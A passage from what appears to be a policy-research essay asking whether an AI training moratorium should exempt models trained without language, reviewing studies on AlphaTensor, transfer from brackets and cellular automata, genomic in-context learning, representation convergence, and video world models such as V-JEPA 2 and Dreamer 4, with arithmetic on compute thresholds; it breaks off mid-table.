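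The computation limit may not catch many of these models either. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate by other researchers that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation used to train general-purpose models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its prohibition threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP and begins monitoring at a hundredth of that, 10²² FLOP. A developer training a specialist model with so little computation would not need an exemption.

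Lowering the limit for biology would bring its own problems. Heim and Koessler think a domain-specific threshold makes sense only if more computation reliably increases risk, and for specialised tools such as AlphaFold2 they think data quality matters much more. A low threshold would also cover many laboratories. Heim and Koessler are less doubtful about a threshold for large models trained on many biological sequences, such as ESM3, but when they wrote there was little evidence on how those models improve with scale.

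Exempting models without language would therefore matter only for the largest biological models, and their lack of language has little to do with what they can do with a virus. Another law would have to cover biological weapons.

### Faster AI research without language

A third danger is AI that improves AI, and a model can contribute to this without acting on its own. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, presented in 2022, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication.

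The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the usual method.

DeepMind turned the search for better methods into a single-player game. It starts with a three-dimensional grid of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. On each move the player subtracts a simple pattern from the grid, and the game ends when every number is zero. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a solution with fewer moves is a faster method. AlphaTensor learned the game without any text and found a 47-move solution for 4 × 4 matrices, though only for an arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

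It also found methods suited to particular chips that were 10–20% faster than commonly used methods for some large matrices. If a whole training run sped up that much, developers could fit noticeably more training under the same limit. But other parts of the run also take time, and methods with fewer multiplications can lose numerical accuracy.

AlphaTensor would easily pass both criteria, and it is probably small enough not to need an exemption. The draft by Scher and colleagues could instead cover it through the ban on research that greatly improves the training of general AI. An exemption for training should therefore explicitly exclude using the system for such research.

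Google's chip-layout system is more controversial. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a neural network could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. The network learned by trying arrangements and receiving a score for each. Google later named the system AlphaChip and said it had used the system in several generations of the chips on which it trains its AI.

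Critics dispute how good Google's chip-design system is. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce the work and found that older methods and commercial software often did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued that the original paper left out details that others needed to check it. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group hadn't pretrained the network on earlier chips and had used much less computation than the original work. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in 2024, but the dispute continued. Google evidently finds the system useful, since the company kept using it, but outsiders still can't say how much it improves Google's chips.

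Even if AlphaChip works as well as Google claims, it affects a moratorium less directly than AlphaTensor does. Heim and Koessler distinguish between improvements in hardware and in algorithms. Better chips make computation cheaper, so more people can afford a given training run, but a model still needs the same amount of computation to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms reduce that amount. A fixed FLOP limit therefore still restrains a developer with better chips, while a developer with better algorithms can train a more capable model within it.

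Language models have since taken over some of this work. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to write and revise programs. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and another of its discoveries cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. AlphaEvolve would not qualify for an exemption under either criterion. A ban on large language models would slow AI research by removing its most versatile tools, but work on systems like AlphaTensor could continue.

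### Narrow skills that need broad data

Whether or not narrow data makes a model safe, it may make the model worse at its job. If some useful narrow skills can be learned only from broad data, a rule that requires narrow data will ban harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem. They gave small neural networks strings of zeros and ones and had them determine whether certain positions contained an odd or even number of ones. Four easy tasks each covered a different set of four positions, and one hard task covered all 16. Extra digits at the start of each string indicated which task to do.

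They trained 40 networks on a mixture of all five tasks and another 40 on the hard task alone. Of the networks with mixed training, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, and most of those needed only about 200 million. None of the networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within two billion, although they saw as many hard examples at each training step as the others did.

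This is probably because the networks solved the hard task in stages. Once a network can compute whether each group of four contains an odd or even number of ones, it only has to combine four results. Networks with two hidden layers, which have room for that extra stage, learned faster than networks with only one. A network that is not trained on the easy tasks has to find the pattern in all 16 positions at once, which is extremely hard.

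Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real skills have this structure. They point out that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text.

The networks were trained only on strings of zeros and ones, so their training data could be "broad" without containing language. A rule that allowed any protein sequence would let a developer include easy proteins along with hard ones, while a rule that allowed only antibody sequences might not. This is a reason to define the permitted domain broadly while strictly banning language. The problem remains if the easier skills can be learned only from text, as might be the case for a model that has to connect a shadow on an X-ray with what doctors know about a disease.

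A developer could instead start with a general model and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small text model from Meta, to make a model specialised in Python code. They deleted parts of it and retrained the rest on Python. They tentatively found that, for a given model size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a new model from scratch or by distillation, which here meant training it to match a larger model's outputs.

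That is a problem for a data-domain criterion, because the least expensive way to build a narrow model may be to start with a model that the criterion bars. Allowing this would also be risky, because the unwanted skills may survive. In some of the small networks, Michaud and colleagues removed as much as they could without losing one task, and found that brief retraining partly restored another task they had meant to remove. A different method, which pushed whole groups of weights towards zero during retraining, did remove it. In the Python experiment, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that knowledge of Python isn't confined to a distinct set of parts. They didn't check whether the cut-down model had lost its other abilities. It is safer for a regulator to rely on a model that was never trained on English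 than on a developer's promise to have removed the English from one that was.

Michaud and colleagues also ask why general models are so capable. These models may have learned a vast number of separate skills, in which case developers should be able to build a strong specialist with only the skills it needs. Or intelligence may depend more on a single general method that works on almost any subject, which would make it hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one. In that case, a protein model that became extraordinarily good at its task might also have learned much of the general method, and the lack of English in its training data would be weaker evidence that it could only do biology.

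## Does training on non-language data produce abilities that carry over to language?

Some abilities carry over. A network trained only on music, brackets or simulated patterns later learns a human language faster than a network with no prior training. The ability that carries over seems to be a general skill with sequences, and the experiments provide no evidence that knowledge about people carries over too.

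Researchers call this carry-over "transfer", a word that covers three different things. A model could transfer factual knowledge, such as what a password is. This would most weaken a data-domain criterion, because a protein model might then contain information about the people who run it. A model could also transfer general computation, such as copying a sequence, matching an opening bracket with its closing one, or working out a rule from examples. Or it could have a head start, meaning that it needs less text to learn English later. A head start often comes from general computation, but it is measured by how quickly a network learns rather than by what it can already do.

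### Music, brackets and Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, tested whether networks learn general computation that carries over to language. They used LSTMs, an older network design that reads a sequence one token at a time, and trained each one on a different kind of data. Then they froze almost all of each network's weights and used Spanish text to train only new word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words. The network could learn Spanish vocabulary but nothing new about how words connect, so any skill at connecting them had to come from the original data.

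They scored the networks by perplexity, which comes from the same loss that developers use in pretraining:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(next word))

A perplexity of 100 means the network's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Original training data | Perplexity on Spanish | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, at Spanish frequencies | 493 | 0% |
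| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Nested brackets | 171 | 47% |
| Java code, without comments | 139 | 56% |
| Turkish | 118 | 64% |
| Spanish | 52 | 100% |

(The last column is a calculation from their results. It compares the losses, which are the logarithms of the perplexities, and sets random words at 0% and Spanish at 100%.)

The brackets are the most striking case because they were only numbers in matching pairs, with no meaning, yet they closed nearly half the gap. The result was the same whether the pairs nested inside each other, as clauses do in a sentence, or crossed at random. The useful skill was apparently just looking back for an earlier token that belongs with the current one.

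The experiment is very unlikely to have transferred facts. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky numbered each language's words separately, so even "Chile" in English and "Chile" in Spanish had unrelated numbers. A network with a perplexity of 256 is also far from being able to write Spanish.

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested the opposite direction, from text to other data. They took GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, retrained about 0.1% of its weights on each new task, and froze the rest. One task was to identify which of 1,195 folds a protein has, given its amino acids. The text-trained network got 12.7% right, compared with 9.3% for a network whose frozen weights were random. A network trained on images got 7.5%, although it did better than the text-trained one at classifying colour photographs.

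General computation carries over between some kinds of data and not others. The random networks also did surprisingly well, scoring 92% on handwritten digits, compared with 98% for the text-trained network. This suggests that much of the success came from the transformer's design.

Whether protein training helps with text matters more for an exemption, but Lu and colleagues didn't test that. Their result is more relevant when a developer starts an "exempt" protein model from a language model's weights.

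### A short course in patterns before the text

In newer experiments the whole network goes on learning after the switch to text, so they measure the head start.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models first on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The best one they found consists of many types of bracket that must all close but may cross, as in ([{])}. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 30 million tokens of these brackets and then on ordinary web text. It reached a given loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion that an identical model trained only on text needed. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

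Hu and colleagues' controls suggest that the model had learned something specific from the rule behind the bracket data. Random strings made later learning worse, and strings that merely repeated themselves, such as 123123, didn't help. Data that copied which tokens tend to follow which in the bracket data, without the rule itself, helped less than the bracket data did.

Hu and colleagues also found that a model trained on brackets and then on English text still used some of the same attention heads for both. Attention heads are the components that let a transformer use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. After the bracket training, the researchers identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the model on text, switched off the other half and tested it. The model predicted text and judged grammar better than it did with a random half switched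 off.

However, in tests of crossing brackets on a smaller model, the shortest training course worked best, and longer ones made the model worse at learning text.

Other researchers have trained models on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used the simplest kind, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained a separate transformer on each of a selection of the 256 possible rules. They then froze each transformer and trained only new input and output layers for puzzles with coloured shapes and for predicting chess moves.

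The models trained on rules with complicated behaviour generally did better than those trained on rules that soon settle into a uniform or repeating pattern. Models trained on some chaotic rules also did poorly, perhaps because those rules are too unpredictable to learn from. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". These tests give limited support for that conjecture, because most of the models eventually solved the puzzles almost perfectly and differed mainly in how quickly they did so, and none of the tests involved language.

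In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on non-language data carries over to language. Their automata run on a 12 × 12 grid whose cells have ten possible states, and a tiny neural network with random weights supplies the rule. Each training sequence has a different rule, so a model can't memorise the rules and has to work out each one from the earlier steps in the sequence.

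Lee and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of automata data and then on text. The largest model's second stage used 98 billion tokens of web text. It reached the final performance of a text-only model 1.6 times as fast and finished with a perplexity about 6% lower. Starting with automata data even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, about ten times as much data. Lee and colleagues think a model that starts with text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words often appear together, while automata data makes it infer hidden rules from the start.

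To find out which weights carried the benefit, the researchers reset different groups of them between the two stages of training. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance most. Keeping the feedforward layers, which seem to store patterns specific to the automata data, made the model slightly worse at learning web text. A model whose starting weights only matched the simple statistics of useful attention weights did worse than the automata-trained one, so the benefit came at least partly from general computation. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why music helps, which is that training on it builds attention weights that track hierarchy and connections between distant notes, and language needs these too.

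The effect on reasoning was less impressive. On school maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The gain was larger on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts. All these models were small and had been trained on a lot of text before the tests.

### A genome model that learns from examples

Chatbots can learn a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have attributed it to special properties of human language. If they were right, a model trained on DNA shouldn't be able to learn this way.

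Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* that Evo 2, a genomic model, can learn a rule from examples in its prompt. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight zeros and ones into another. One rule flips every digit and then sets the first four to zero, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. They translated the digits into DNA letters. If A stood for 0 and C for 1, that example became ACACCCAA followed by AAAAAACC. The model saw up to 128 examples of a rule, then had to apply it to a new string. The choice of letters changed from trial to trial, so knowledge of real genes would not have helped much.

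With one example, Evo 2 did worse than a simple program that always guesses the most common answer. With 128 examples, the two larger versions got more than 40% right, and accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. The guessing program didn't improve. Qwen3-14B, a text model trained with a similar amount of computation, got nearly 35% right on the same rules written in random digits.

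This result doesn't show that Evo 2 learns better than Qwen3. Qwen3 scored only 12.5% on the rule "copy the string unchanged", which it learns easily when the examples come in a familiar layout with arrows and line breaks. Breslow and colleagues therefore call their result an existence proof. The test was also fairly easy in that 128 examples are half of all possible strings. The 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 did hardly any better than the 7-billion one, so the ability may stop improving with model size, at least on rules like these.

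Still, this is the most relevant of the experiments for a moratorium, because the largest Evo 2 model is over the draft agreement's limit and is the sort of model an exemption would let through. It can work out rules that have nothing to do with biology, but it can't take instructions in English, so its user has to encode every task as strings in a four-letter alphabet.

### Why facts don't come along

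None of these experiments transferred factual knowledge, and most could not have. A model can learn from brackets that whatever opens must close, but not that Paris exists. Breslow and colleagues left out questions such as what a country's capital is, because a model can't answer them unless it has already seen the capitals, however good it is at finding rules.

General computation would make those facts quicker to learn once somebody supplied the text. A drafter therefore has to worry more about what the owner of an exempt model does with it after training than about what the model has learned by then.

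### Do different models arrive at the same picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either recovers that world. If a strong form of this were true, the kind of training data would matter much less.

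To test this they had to compare what goes on inside different models. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, and two networks' lists can't be compared number by number. But one can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture they found the *k* other pictures with the closest representations, and for its caption the *k* closest captions. Then they counted how many of these neighbours belonged to the same picture–caption pairs:

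alignment = average over all pairs of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

A score of 1 means that the two models have all the same neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which is far above chance but means that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

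"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a mathematical argument, which assumes an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Any two events then occur together equally often in the pictures and in the descriptions, so a model that learns which things occur together will find the same pattern in either. The paper acknowledges that real data doesn't meet this assumption. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

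Protein sequences and novels are further apart still, because they aren't two views of the same events. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two kinds of data share may put a ceiling on how far models of them can align. They also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, and they give a predictor of protein structure as an example of a system that might not converge. So even if the hypothesis is right, it provides little reason to think a protein model will come to understand people. (It is more worrying for video, which shows people going about their lives.)

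Scientific models seem to converge with one another to some extent. A group at MIT reported in late 2025 that nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins represent matter in similar ways, although this broke down for structures very unlike their training data. This similarity doesn't show that the models have learned anything about people.

Critics have since questioned how much convergence there is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger models can look more alike by chance. They tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, which raises chance similarity on many of the usual measures. They also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every pair of layers from two models and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score by accident.

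To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity again many times, and counted only similarity above a level that chance would rarely reach. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models this way. On a common measure of the overall arrangement of the representations, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues had used, it stayed near 0.85. As language models become more capable, they match vision models more closely in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent them.

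The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of measure. Gröger and colleagues cite evaluations from 2025 that had already warned of this, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds a link between performance and similarity only when it measures similarity by counting shared neighbours. Other objections are philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a better account of what a representation is about, researchers who rely on the hypothesis may mistake accidental correlations for shared content. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but finds it unclear what "reality" they are supposed to converge on.

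Shared neighbours may make it easier to connect a vision model to a language model, but they don't give a model trained only on pictures the information in the captions.

### How much language training an exempt run could replace

The head start is the kind of transfer that a drafter can put numbers on. Suppose a moratorium limits training on language to *L* FLOP but exempts training on brackets, automata or proteins. A developer does the exempt training first and then switches to text. For a model of fixed size, computation is proportional to the number of tokens. If the exempt stage saves a share *s* of the text, a run that would have taken *C* FLOP on text alone now takes (1 − *s*) × *C*. It stays legal as long as

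C ≤ L / (1 − s)

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, training on brackets cut the text needed from 1.63 to about 1.07 billion tokens, a saving of 34% if the exempt bracket tokens don't count. Under the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could then match a text-only run of about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lee and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times, a saving of 37.5%, which would let the developer match a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

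To match much larger runs, the exempt stage would have to save far more:

| Text-only run to match | Share of the text the exempt stage must save |
|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% |
| 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 50% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 90% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 99% |

With a saving of 37.5%, a run that normally takes 10²⁵ FLOP would still need 6.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP on text, more than six times the limit. The gain is also small compared with the 5- to 20-fold improvements Heim and Koessler cite for post-training.

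Developers could use this technique even under a moratorium with no exemptions, because the automata stage takes too little compute to be monitored. For a model with 3 billion parameters, training on 164 million automata tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a three-thousandth of the draft's monitoring threshold. If the automata stage kept the same proportion to the text in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

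An exemption for very large runs would matter only if a very large amount of non-language data saved much more training text than a small amount does. The evidence on this is mixed. Training on too many brackets did harm, and the benefit of ten-state automata peaked and then levelled off, but two-state automata kept helping as the data grew. The speed-up on one set of web text also rose from 1.3× to 1.6× when Lee and colleagues went from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters. 1.6× may not be the limit, since they didn't test models trained on trillions of tokens. None of these experiments started with proteins or weather records, the data that an exemption would cover.

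Under the draft agreement, a developer could add about 17 billion tokens of English to the largest ESM3 without reporting it. By the same arithmetic, a speed-up of 1.6 would make them equivalent to about 27 billion. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs 20 tokens per parameter, or nearly 2 trillion for a model of this size. The developer would have about 1.4% of that, so the result would probably be a poor language model.

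That could change if Lee and colleagues achieve their ultimate goal of doing all the pretraining on synthetic data and adding meaning afterwards with a small, carefully chosen body of text. If this cut the text needed by 99%, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP language model with 10²² FLOP of language training, which is right at the draft's monitoring threshold. A drafter could prevent this by counting the exempt computation toward the total once anyone trains the model on language. It would then be unlawful to train the largest ESM3 model on any English, because its training already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

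## Can video, robot and simulation data lead to general AI?

Video is the hardest case for a rule that exempts narrow AI based on its training data. A rule that bans only text would let developers train on unlimited video, and public research datasets alone hold more than a million hours of it. Unlike a protein database, video shows people using tools, working together and dealing with the consequences of their actions. Robot recordings and simulations raise the same problem on a smaller scale, and they also record which action led to which result.

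### LeCun's bet against language

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks video, robot and simulation data are the route to human-level AI. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised just over $1 billion to pursue it.

One of his arguments compares the amount of data in text with the amount in vision. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone (about 1.7 million bytes a second, for a child awake eleven hours a day). From this the child learns about gravity and how objects behave, without anyone labelling what it sees.

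Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. A few hundred bytes of text can explain how vaccines work, and a child could watch a kitchen for years without learning that. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it is still dense with information about how the world works.

His other argument is about what language models can't do. In *World Models*, his slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. According to Brown University (2026), which hosted the lecture, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

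Most of the big AI companies still bet on scaling up language models. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* contrasts him with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which talk about reaching superintelligence this way. LeCun's own slide supplies a good argument for their side, because language models learned code and mathematics, the skills an AI would need to improve other AIs, before any robot could clear a table. Text is also a shortcut to knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate.

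Exempting video would be reckless even if a drafter can't tell whether LeCun is right. If he is wrong, the exemption probably allows models that can't become general on their own. But if he is right, the moratorium would block an approach that can't lead to general AI and exempt the only one that can.

He wants to use scientific data as well as video, according to Brown University, and The News International reports that AMI will develop a "universal world model" as the basis for a general intelligent system. A company could train such a system without text and truthfully describe its data as scientific and sensor data, so an exemption for "scientific data" might well cover it.

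### How a model learns from video

Developers can train a video model without labels. They hide or damage part of a clip and train the model to predict what was there, using the original clip as the right answer.

Many video generators learn by removing noise. In the version that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe, the developer takes a clean clip *x₁* and random noise *x₀* of the same size, and mixes them:

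x_τ = (1 − τ) × x₀ + τ × x₁

When τ is close to 0 the mixture is nearly all noise, and when it is close to 1 the clip is nearly clean. The network *f* receives the mixture and estimates the direction from the noise to the clip. Training shrinks the squared error:

loss = ‖f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To make a new video, the developer starts with pure noise and moves it a small step in the estimated direction, again and again, until a picture appears. A network can't do this well for a clip of a falling glass unless it has learned something about how glasses fall. (Developers usually compress the frames first, but the aim is still to recover the whole picture.)

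The other method predicts abstract features instead of pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, whose co-authors include LeCun, argue that a model shouldn't spend its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They cut each clip into small blocks and hide some of them. An encoder *E* turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, and a predictor *P* estimates the lists for the hidden blocks:

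loss = |P(E(visible blocks)) − E′(whole clip)|, measured at the hidden blocks

If the encoder turned every clip into the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent that, a second encoder, *E′*, produces the target. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, and training never adjusts them directly to make the task easier.

### Robot arms that plan from photographs

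Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 this way on more than a million hours of internet video, with no captions. They then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's position and grip. The second network predicts how the features of a scene will change if the arm makes a given movement.

To give the robot a task, the researchers show it a photograph of the goal. The program samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far the predicted result's features are from those of the photograph. It then samples around the best candidates, for ten rounds in all. The arm makes the best movement found, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, the same kind of search took four minutes even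 with a tenth of the samples.

Researchers tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model trained to imitate human operators, succeeded in 15% and 10%. V-JEPA 2 did worse when the task was only to grasp the box, succeeding in 25% of trials.

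The system plans without language, but its planning is limited. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate stages. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The system's predictions get worse the further ahead they extend.

Another test is more relevant to fears about AI that understands people. The researchers used V-JEPA 2 to predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later, out of 3,568 possible actions such as "wash sink". They trained only a small extra network on labelled examples. The right action was among the top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged across action types. The previous best system, which contained a language model and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. So a model can learn something about human behaviour from video alone. Predicting how a safety inspector will react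 is much harder than predicting the next second in a kitchen, but a protein model has no comparable knowledge of people to build on.

V-JEPA 2 also took little computation to train. Assran and colleagues estimate that training the largest version at full resolution throughout would have taken one chip about 60 years, and their shortcuts cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years. An A100 chip running at full speed for seven years performs about 7 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of the draft agreement's 10²⁴ limit. A developer could therefore train V-JEPA 2 with approval, without needing an exemption. An exemption for video would matter only for models trained with more than ten times as much computation, and nobody knows what those models would learn.

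### Practising in imagination

A world model, as LeCun uses the term, predicts what will happen after a given action. The robot uses V-JEPA 2's second network, which is a world model, to search for a good next move. An agent can also practise inside a world model, using a neural network that learned from video as its simulator.

Hafner and colleagues built an agent called Dreamer 4 that learned the video game Minecraft this way:

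1. They trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, until it could predict how the picture changes after each action.
2. They trained the same network to imitate the players on a set of tasks and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. They let the agent practise without the game. From a recorded moment, the agent picks an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the agent picks again. Training then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and less likely if they turned out worse.

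Rewards lose 0.3% of their value for each step of delay. At 20 steps a second, a reward 20 seconds away counts for about 30% as much as an immediate one, so the agent has some reason to prepare for later rewards.

The main test was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour games. That sounds hopeless, but no earlier agent had done it without practising in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe, a difficult step on the way to the diamond, in 29% of games. (An earlier version, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), did find diamonds without any human recordings, but it learned by playing the actual game.)

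One comparison bears directly on the argument between LeCun and the language companies. Hafner and colleagues also built an agent from Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from text and images, using far more data and computation than Dreamer 4. It made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Some of Dreamer 4's lead came from practice in imagination, but even when both agents only imitated human players, a world model trained to predict video was a better starting point for this game than Gemma 3.

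Dreamer 4 used almost no language. It received each task as one of 20 labels, and the only words in its training data were probably those on the game's screens, such as the names of items. But the researchers chose the 20 tasks and put them in the order that leads to a diamond, so they supplied the long-range plan. They also point out that text descriptions could easily replace the labels.

The world model needed few recorded actions, which is the most worrying result for a data-domain criterion. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on all the video but with actions for only the first 100 hours. On two measures of how accurately it predicted the effects of actions, this version achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having actions for all the video. They hope to use ordinary web video in the same way. A developer could train a model mostly on videos of people going about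 their lives, then add a small amount of data that connects it to a robot or a keyboard.

### Puzzles for a video generator

Google's Veo 3 generates short videos from written prompts. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could do things its developers hadn't trained it for. They gave it a picture as the first frame and an instruction, such as to move a red circle along the white path of a maze to a green circle, and checked the eight-second video it produced. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each as a rough survey and measured performance on seven tasks more carefully, analysing 18,384 videos in all.

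| Task | Veo 3, best of ten tries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a 5 × 5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Line up the right number of animals | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Trace the edges in a photograph | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialist program |

The improvement over Veo 2, released a few months earlier, is large. But a maze counted as solved if any of the ten videos was right, so a score of 78% could mean that a single try works only one time in seven.

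These results are hard to credit to video alone, because a language model rewrites each prompt before it reaches Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues say the answers to some tasks, such as Sudoku, probably come from the rewriter. To check, they gave several of the puzzles to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, and it couldn't reliably solve the mazes from images. It beat Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as text but fell behind on larger ones. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference, with a gap of at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst wording on a task about completing symmetrical patterns.

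Researchers disagree about what Veo is doing when it solves a maze. Wiedemer and colleagues compare its frames to the steps that a chatbot writes down as it reasons. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) finds that most of the reasoning happens across the rounds of noise removal instead. If that's right, an inspector couldn't follow the model's reasoning by watching the finished video. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) considers it an open question whether video generators learn a structured model of the world at all. *Programmable World Model* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it, arguing that training on pixels rewards a model for making each frame look plausible without requiring it to keep track of an object behind a door.

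### The newest systems have more language in them

Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which appeared on 27 October 2026, generates a world that a user can walk around in. It is the most advanced interactive world model so far, and it depends heavily on language. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), users type changes while the scene is running, and the characters talk back. Between the user's instructions, Google's language model Gemini monitors and steers the scene.

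The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports an experiment in which Gemini, a language model, broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4, a video model, simulated the steps and their physics. Genie 4's scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3, but text within them is still unreliable.

This is some evidence for the language companies' side, since Google has one of the best video models in the world and still uses a language model to plan. It isn't strong evidence, because customers like to type instructions, and Google would probably want to offer that even if the video model could do the planning.

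Robot developers have had more success with less language. *EgoScale* (2026) describes training robot hands on first-person videos of people, with labels that record how the hands move. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that EgoScale used over 20,000 hours of such video and that the error fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours:

error ≈ a − b × log(hours)

Each doubling of the data therefore reduces the error by the same amount. Another project, Dyna-2, used a million hours of data, between five and six doublings more. It reports better predictions of robots' actions and better performance by the robots. *Open-HumanWAM* also finds that more varied data helps, independently of the number of hours.

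These robots are getting better at manual tasks, and nothing in the results suggests that they are also learning to reason about other subjects. But the trend gives developers a reason to collect as much video of people as they can. Many robot controllers also start from a model trained on internet text, as the Gemma 3 agent in Minecraft does. Even careful filtering of the hand videos doesn't remove what the model learned from that text.

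### Where the language hides

A video model can take in language through captions, written instructions, the soundtrack or words on the screen. The models above differ greatly in how much language they used.

| Model | Language in training | How the user sets a task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | No captions; some words on screen | Photograph of the goal | Features, used to choose arm movements |
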